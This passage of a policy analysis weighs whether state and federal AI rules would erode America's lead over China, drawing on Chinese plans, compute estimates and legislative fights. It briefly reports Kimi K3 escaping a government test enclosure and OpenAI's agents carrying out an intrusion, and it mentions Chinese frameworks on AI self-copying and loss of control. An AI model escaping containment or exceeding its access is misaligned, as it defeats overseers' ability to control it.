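The American lead looks much larger in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, or ratios of 25 to one and 50 to one. Because the analysis compares two chipmakers rather than two countries, it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers buy, smuggle or rent abroad, which would narrow it. Anthropic also cites an estimate that, if Washington tightened its restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The present ratio is presumably lower.

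A country with far fewer chips can still be only months behind in models. A follower already knows that a capability is possible, and often roughly how to get it, so it wastes less computing power on failed experiments. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers. A chip made in 2026 may affect the models of 2027 more than those of 2026. Anthropic expects the American advantage in chips to become a larger lead in models, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and AI is doing more of the research. Moonshot's record is some evidence against this. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes the company as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

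Customers care about price as well as ability. In Mozilla's comparison, one open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 30 percent as much. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A company that wants to sort invoices doesn't need the best model, so Chinese companies could gain customers without closing the gap in ability.

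Some American companies have already switched to Chinese models. GLM-5.2 was among the ten most used models in June on OpenRouter, which offers more than 400, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). OpenRouter's users can change models easily and probably care more about price than most buyers do. Anthropic wrote a month earlier that large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones. But in November the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models, The Record reported. The chairs called the trend a security risk.

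A company's interest and the country's also differ here. When an American firm replaces Claude with a Chinese model running on its own computers, Anthropic loses revenue, but the firm gets cheaper AI and the American economy may gain. The country has a separate reason to worry if the model contains hidden weaknesses or if firms come to depend on Chinese updates. For use abroad, Anthropic relies mostly on a scenario rather than measurements. In it, Huawei and Alibaba data centres are spreading through poorer countries by 2028 with second-best but cheap models, and Beijing is gaining influence over those markets. The United States could then be losing customers even if its models were a year ahead.

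### What compliance costs

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. It also reports that some types of system could cost as much as €400,000 to bring into compliance. Neither figure is specific to frontier models, and the 2021 estimate predates the final Act by three years.

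The two figures also give very different results for a large model. For a training run that cost $80 million, 17 percent would be nearly $14 million, while €400,000 would be around half of one percent of the cost. A frontier developer could pay either sum. But neither figure measures how long the rules would delay a model, and a company can spend a great deal on compliance staff without any delay.

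*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that even with unlimited money, people checking and correcting systems by hand could not work fast enough to keep future AI in compliance. If so, a law that required constant human review would cause a long delay. The paper proposes automating the checks rather than dropping the rules, and its argument is a prediction, not based on any measured delay.

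California's *SB 53* (2025) is narrower. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They don't have to obtain approval or wait for an official to read the report. New York's RAISE Act is also mainly a transparency law, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. A company could write most of the paperwork for either law while it was still testing the model, so the delay should be short, though it could be longer in practice.

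SB 53's main duties fall on developers that train models above a set amount of computing power and have revenue above $500 million (California Legislature, 2025). *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the bill, cites expert estimates that a training run at the bill's computing threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early start-up. Such thresholds address the complaint that rules crush small firms, but they don't protect the national lead, because the companies still covered are the ones that hold it. A badly designed rule for small firms could slow the spread of AI through the economy, but it would hardly affect how far America's best model is ahead of China's.

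The cost of SB 53 to those companies is much less clear. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers the state's own expenses, such as enforcing whistleblower protections and possibly running a public computing cluster. Lehane gave no estimate of d for state laws, and Amodei gave none for his proposed tests.

Release dates offer a little indirect evidence of how much rules slow developers. SB 53, which covers Anthropic, took effect in January 2026. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in early June and Claude Fable 5.1 only 84 days later. The law evidently didn't stop Anthropic from releasing better models in quick succession. It may still have delayed each release by a few days, but nobody can observe when Anthropic would have released the same models without it.

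### Delay against lead

Delay has not been measured, so the table shows how much of the lead four possible delays would use up. One week is an illustrative guess for extra paperwork. Two weeks is the waiting period Anthropic adopted as an experiment, and 60 and 90 days are the ends of the range Amodei proposed in November for delaying the use of a new model to improve later ones. The percentages assume that China does not slow down and that each day of waiting sets American developers back a full day.

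| Delay | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| 2 weeks | 15% | 7% | 6% |
| 60 days | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 90 days | 97% | 45% | 37% |

A disclosure law that shortens the American lead by a week matters little under any of these estimates. A rule that shortens it by three months matters more, and someone who trusts Raschka's figure has reason to oppose it unless the safety benefit is very large or America can lengthen its lead by other means. Someone who trusts CAISI's figure has less reason to oppose it. Because the choice between the two measures matters for policy, a lobbyist who quotes whichever one suits the occasion should have to explain why.

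It also matters whether a rule delays release or research. If a company has to wait two weeks before selling each new model, its engineers can work on the next one in the meantime, so the company stays about two weeks behind where it would have been, however many models it releases. A rule against using a new model for research slows the work itself, so the losses can add up. Suppose a company builds a new generation every 12 weeks, and a waiting period sets it back three weeks each time because its engineers have to keep using the older model. After four generations it has lost 12 weeks, almost all of a 93-day lead. America would need a much longer lead to stay ahead for long under such a rule.

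The published estimates could also exaggerate the harm from a testing rule. Raschka counts only models that the public can use. If a law held an American model back for 60 days of testing, the lead would shrink by up to 60 days on his measure, even though the company already had the model and could let the government or selected defenders use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. His measure uses the release date, which matters to customers, but national security may depend on when the model first works.

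### Chips, power, people and copying

If chip controls and action against copying produced the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, the gain over Raschka's three months would be nine to 21 months, far more than any delay in the table. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at this range, so it is better read as an ambition than a forecast. But even a third of the smaller gain, three months, would exceed a 60-day delay by about a month.

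The case that chips matter has support beyond Anthropic's word. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips on China's AI development "huge, really huge". American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The export controls don't prevent this, because the law covers selling chips but not renting time on them. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May. A delay in closing the gap could well affect the American lead more than a week of paperwork in California.

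The effects of electricity and talent on the lead are harder to express in months. China has plenty of cheap energy, and by Lehane's figures it added more than eight times as much power capacity as the United States in 2024. But China is short of chips, whereas American companies have chips and worry about finding power for them. Slow permits for power lines could therefore reduce America's advantage in chips, but nobody has convincingly worked out by how much. Anthropic grants that Chinese labs have world-class talent but says a lack of computing power holds them back. If so, losing or gaining a few researchers would change the lead less than a large shipment of chips would.

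According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

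The officials are right about distillation, which developers everywhere use, often on their own models, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. How much distillation contributes matters more for judging the national lead. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to Moonshot's scaling of data, algorithms, architecture, tools and training environments, which sounds more like ordinary engineering than copying.

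The American official's view is awkward for companies that oppose domestic rules, because a follower that depends on American models also has to wait when the Americans wait. A company that attributes Chinese progress to copying when it asks for a law against distillation, and to Chinese engineering when it asks for relief from disclosure rules, needs to say how much each contributes.

Theft of a model's weights hurts the leader more than distillation does. Anthropic notes that distilling a model well still takes a fair amount of computing power, whereas a thief with the weights needs chips only to run the model. A rule that made such theft much less likely could be worth a delay of several weeks, even to someone who cared only about staying ahead of China.

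## Whether China is racing, and under what rules

An American delay reduces the national lead only if Chinese developers carry on as before. Executives who cite China often also assume that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first and that it lets Chinese companies try without restraint. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, relied on the second assumption after DeepSeek released R1, when he said that Joe Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted by Transformer. China's binding measures on generative AI had come into force in August 2023, two months before Biden signed the order. But they were a different kind of rule, and a government can strictly censor chatbots while its laboratories race to build AGI.

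### What Beijing's plans ask for

The 2017 plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, contained a term that some translators render as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant finds the case for the second translation compelling and adds that even the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" need not mean a machine that outperforms people at every task. If the second translation is right, China was seeking AI that works in many fields, as today's chatbots already do.

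The fullest account of current policy is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), from the State Council, China's cabinet. The cabinet wants the adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Smart devices include AI phones, connected cars, robots and wearables, so selling new phones could bring China much closer to these targets. Most of the text is about using AI in factories, farms, schools, clinics and government offices, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. But the cabinet also wants breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and research into several kinds of model.

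The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, is harder to interpret. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. One phrase concerns general AI, and it only encourages exploring paths towards it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. Whether that is right depends on the translation and on whether the 2017 plan counts as consequential.

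Johanna Costigan told DigiChina that the government left AGI out of its 2026 work report, so she thinks officials see it as a longer-term goal rather than a pressing one. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that Beijing puts broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Chorzempa noticed how much China's plan resembles the Trump administration's. Chinese planners also want to accelerate nearly everything, and they write of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". They want China to win at AI, but they don't define winning as reaching AGI.

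Published plans can't rule out a secret project. But an AGI effort on the American scale would need enormous computing power under unified control, and Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise it. The closest the government has come is saying in the Five-Year Plan that it intends to look into building ultra-large clusters.

### Money and computing power

Transformer compares Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), which had raised about $2 billion, with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the countries, because Zhipu is a start-up and a company like Alibaba can pay for AI from its other businesses. Amadori and colleagues cite a larger Chinese figure, the 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) that the state-owned Bank of China announced for AI and robotics. That is about a third of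 what OpenAI alone planned to spend on data centres over three years.

Such totals leave out several kinds of Chinese support that Charles Sun of Yale described to DigiChina. Energy subsidies have reportedly halved the power bills of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips, and the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. Sun concludes that the state doesn't tell companies which models to build, but makes it cheap for them to follow its priorities. Ben Murphy, also in DigiChina, adds that the new plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical approaches in state-funded projects. A company could therefore use public money to pursue AGI, even if the officials who approved the funding wanted better factories.

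Because of the controls on chips, China is trying to get more out of the chips it has. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China points out in the same collection that Chinese organisations use cloud services at a much lower rate than American ones, about 28 percent compared with 60. Many run their own small data centres, which compete for scarce chips and use them inefficiently. She thinks the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but that it can pool existing computing power.

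A country that economises like this may not be racing for AGI, but it can still stay close behind. By the estimates already described, the best Chinese models trail by two to eight months. L − d depends on how fast Chinese developers move, not on what they are trying to reach, so an American delay could still shrink the lead even if Beijing has no AGI project. Beijing's aims matter more for predicting how it would respond if America slowed down or proposed an agreement.

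### What a Chinese developer has to do

A company offering a new chatbot to the public in mainland China has to file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The filing, required under rules in force since March 2022, describes the kind of algorithm and includes the company's own assessment of it.

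The interim measures on generative AI added more requirements in August 2023. The company must use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, and keep the model from producing content that undermines the state or conflicts with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the sampled questions that it ought to refuse. In practice, officials also test the model and decide when the public may use it. Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. Since September 2025, the company has also had to label what the model generates with a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data.

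China's rules place a heavier burden on developers before release than California's SB 53, which doesn't make them wait for an official's approval. But much of what the Chinese rules cover is political speech, along with privacy, discrimination and other ordinary consumer harms. A model could answer every political question acceptably and still help someone make a weapon. The generative AI measures also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they can delay a launch without stopping work on the next model. These rules are weak evidence that China shares America's worries about catastrophe, but they do disprove the claim that Chinese companies face no rules.

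The rules have not kept companies out of the market either. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told DigiChina that Chinese regulators often let a technology grow and step in once a concrete risk appears. In other cases they act early to make a technology possible, as with driverless taxis, which now operate in more than 20 cities in China and six in the United States. Waiting for a risk to appear works tolerably well for harms that start small, but poorly for catastrophes, because the first incident may already be disastrous.

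Beijing has dealt with catastrophic risk mostly through frameworks and guidelines, which carry less force than law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how their language developed. In September 2024 a safety framework published under the internet regulator's guidance stated that it could not rule out AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. A year later the framework also included the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to Thorbecke, a newer framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, which is close to the first reason Amodei gave for slowing down.

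In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China has not proposed the embedded evaluators Anthropic wants. If Anthropic is right that three of 13 leading Chinese labs have published safety evaluations, practice lags further behind. The danger is real for Chinese models too, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the British AI Security Institute's test enclosure in August.

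On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the current measures on public services largely omit. Some caution about the promise is reasonable because the State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023 and put the same agency in charge of spreading AI through the economy.

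### "The Most Dangerous Fiction" and the case against it

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, argued in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he writes that the story of an American-Chinese contest for dominance was a fiction from the start and "in significant regards" still is. A race requires the other side to be trying to win too, and he finds the stronger forms of the story almost only in the West. Many of the people who tell it gain investment, looser rules or influence from it. The race to AGI that does exist, he says, is between companies based mostly in the United States.

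Despite his title, he finds it plausible that AI will at some stage let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, as the dominance doctrine predicts. But he doubts that China is competing for that advantage. Someone who accepts both points could conclude that America should hurry while nobody else is competing, or that it should use the time to be careful.

In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project. They also described a 2024 resolution, drafted by Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo, that proposed an AI security oversight system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also denies that a race to AGI is under way. *Superintelligence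 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the two wrote with Rendall, points out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. It adds that one wouldn't expect a government bent on winning such a race to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, as America has decided to do on certain conditions.

Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through society, but write that it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say China is backing several routes to AGI at once: large language models, systems modelled on the brain, combinations of AI with brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

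Both sides cite Chinese research on the embodied route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. Transformer cites him as a sign that Chinese scientists mean something different by the term, while CSET sees this kind of research as another way of pursuing AGI. CSET is more convincing on this point, since a scientist who rejects the American method may still want the same result. But funding several lines of research is ordinary science policy, and it doesn't show that Beijing feels the urgency of a race or would give up safety to arrive first.

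Chinese companies fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument less well. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

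Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis therefore holds up better for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies, and better for 2025 than for late 2026. Statements of ambition are easy to make, and Chinese founders, like American ones, have investors to impress. But Amodei fears that a rival could pull ahead through self-improving AI, and that would take only one capable company trying to do it, whether or not Beijing told it to.

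His remark about whom American companies are racing is the most directly relevant to domestic rules, because a law that slows all of those companies eases the pressure they put on one another but not the pressure from DeepSeek. Executives who cite only China leave out their American competitors.

### Whether the story can start the race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the dangers of race rhetoric before ChatGPT existed. It acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announcement of its own ambitions. A later worry is that the rhetoric could cause the race it describes. American leaders say that whoever wins AI will dominate the world, and they restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as an economic tool could then conclude that they must not lose and spend accordingly, and American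 leaders could point to that spending as evidence of a race. Rendall and colleagues think China is not racing now but may feel compelled to if the race story becomes widely accepted.

Some of this may already have happened. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that planners wrote the previous Five-Year Plan before the main American chip controls, and treated AI and semiconductors as part of ordinary modernisation. The new plan puts more emphasis on security and control over critical technologies. Triolo's comparison fits the theory, but generative AI also arrived between the two plans and would have raised Beijing's interest anyway. If the controls did push China towards self-reliance, the speeches may have added little to the effect of the policy. The order of events also fits the theory less well, because a Chinese plan set off the American alarm in 2017.

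In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration published its action plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks told Transformer that at a meeting in Shanghai soon afterward, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If so, the race argument works against caution in both Washington and Beijing. But this is one person's comment, and Chinese officials later strengthened their language about loss of control.

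Ó hÉigeartaigh also sees a danger in the two sides holding different beliefs about AI. In another passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. An American government that expected superintelligence within two years might treat a Chinese data centre as a mortal threat, and Chinese officials who thought they were building something like a better steam engine would not understand why.

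### How Chinese officials and experts read the Americans

Chinese commentary on American executives is mostly official or semi-official, and the commentators have their own interests. In September 2026 Global Times, a state newspaper, attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported. Beijing has an obvious reason for this criticism, because Amodei's plan would keep advanced chips out of China during the slowdown. But the criticism has some basis, since Amodei tied the length of the slowdown to the size of the American lead. Chinese officials have also rejected American accusations of AI theft as "groundless".

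Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and that China must strengthen its AI security across the board. This is the national-security argument with the countries' roles reversed, and his ministry would gain responsibilities if others accepted it. Chinese developers also use security as a selling point, promoting open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. They have one good example in Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

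Chinese leaders have also begun to talk about the danger that worries Amodei most. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In mid-November, a few days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

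The essay supports Shultz's objection that Amodei implied without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. It does not call for slowing down, but Amodei himself already regarded AI as an existential risk in January, eight months before he asked developers to slow down.

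## The argument in fights over particular rules, 2024 to 2026

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, those that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Transformer calls it the first American proposal that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them.

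Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". That would be true only if the bill delayed American developers by more than their lead over China. A written protocol and a yearly audit could hardly have delayed them that long. The rule against risky releases might have, if developers could not tell which risks a court would find unreasonable and held their models back for months.

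OpenAI made a more careful version of the argument. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that frontier AI mattered so much for American competitiveness and national security that the federal government should regulate it instead of the states. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. The bill covered any company doing business in California, so moving away would not help. Wiener also thought that testing models for catastrophic abilities could only benefit national security. Kwon's point was about who should make the rules, and a federal law with the same duties would have delayed OpenAI just as much.

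Anthropic faced the same Chinese competitors and reached a different conclusion. In a July letter, it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions beforehand, and to drop a planned new agency. Legislators made many of these changes in mid-August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill. Kwon wrote to Wiener on the same day as Amodei's letter, about a week after the amendments, but did not take them into account.

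Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention China, and he disagreed with the view, close to Kwon's main argument, that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the bill. Newsom's written reasons suggest that he worried more about the effect on California's economy than about a Chinese lead, though he may have had reasons he didn't put in writing.

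### The ten-year ban on state laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models or automated decisions. The ban was a short provision in a huge budget bill that passed by one vote, so the result is weak evidence of what members thought of the China argument. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

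Meta helped pay for the wider campaign against state laws by funding the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. Transformer quotes the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, as saying that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI, Kelly accused American lawmakers who wanted more regulation of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Kelly was attacking the motives of people who want rules, which has no bearing on how long a rule would delay a model.

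The China argument also could not justify a ban this broad. The national lead depends on a handful of frontier developers, but the ban would have covered state rules on deepfakes, software that screens job applicants and much else that doesn't affect how those developers train their models. Someone worried only about the lead could have asked Congress to override just the state rules on frontier models, a narrower request that Lehane had described two months earlier.

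Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times op-ed in June and proposed a federal transparency standard instead, although he wrote that he sympathised with the worry about competing with China. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money, and then negotiated a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the imitation of musicians' voices. Their deal failed over children, artists and the rights of states, despite the prospect of falling behind China. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, though that total exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

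### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Amodei's statement

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI, and they recommended starting with transparency. Wiener followed much of their advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The new law kept the published safety plans and incident reports but dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the rule against releasing a model with unreasonable risks. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed up to federal or European ones. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

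In October David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening the public to get rules that suited it, and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that hurt start-ups. Amodei answered him and other critics in a statement that Anthropic published that month. He said that SB 53 exempted smaller companies, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. In response to the argument that state rules could "hand China the lead", he wrote that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips they can't make themselves", rather than one state law that applied only to the largest companies.

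Amodei's comparison is persuasive, even though the largest companies hold the national lead. SB 53 makes developers write documents, whereas a large supply of advanced chips could speed up Chinese developers for years. But he gave no estimate of either effect, and Anthropic sells no chips. He was also writing about only one law, and he agreed in the same statement that a uniform federal standard would be better than a patchwork of state laws. He said he had supported SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

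New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the original version would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Leading the Future, a political fund that the firm started with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Leading the Future, as quoted by Transformer, opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to remove the rule on releases, cut the fines and bring most of the text close to California's. The industry thus got a lighter law, but it would have wanted no state law at all if any state rule endangered the national lead.

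### The December 2025 order and the federal bills of 2026

By November Republican leaders in Congress were trying again to override state laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump wrote on social media that China would easily catch up unless the United States had one federal standard, and suggested putting it in the annual defence bill. Including it there would have made preemption look like a measure against a hostile state. Legislators also use the defence bill to carry proposals that would fail on their own, because Congress passes one every year. The final version left preemption out.

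Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. He set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. In the order he wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He also made three complaints that don't depend on China: that fifty sets of rules were hard on start-ups, that some states were making companies build ideological bias into their models, and that states were regulating beyond their own borders.

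The order put pressure on states but could not repeal their laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

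In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. This would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

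The draft would also replace the state duties with federal ones. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would have to explain how they protect unpublished model weights and how they handle dangers from models used only inside the company, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

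Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI". But the federal duties resemble the state ones, so developers would need about as long to meet them. A company would no longer have to satisfy several versions of the same rule, which would help but would probably save days rather than months on a frontier model. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states.

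In July members of both parties introduced part of the draft as a separate House bill, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Senators from both parties were working on their own bill but had stalled by late September. Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to continue after the November elections.

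### Officials answer the call to slow down

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was already using the China argument before Amodei asked for a slower pace. In June he said America's biggest risk on AI was that China would get ahead, according to Seth's *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). On 8 September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026) adds that Trump had aimed similar warnings largely at people who wanted to slow AI development or limit data centre construction.

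States were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, because residents objected to the noise, water use and cost of electricity. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro required developers that wanted state permits to make binding commitments on energy prices and the environment, and to get local approval before the state would review their applications. Such rules could delay a data centre by far longer than SB 53 delays a model, so the China argument is stronger against them than against disclosure laws. The difference is smaller if a developer can build the same data centre in another state.

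On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day. Trump replied the next day that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he accepted the need for some regulation without saying what it should be, and that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about things he said would not happen.

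Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, allowed for "some guardrails" but told CNN that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He repeatedly argued against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei had asked for a slowdown no longer than the American lead over China, a limit he designed to meet this objection. Johnson treated the slowdown as a halt. He would have given a better answer by arguing that the lead is too uncertain to use up safely, or that a temporary limit would be hard to lift.

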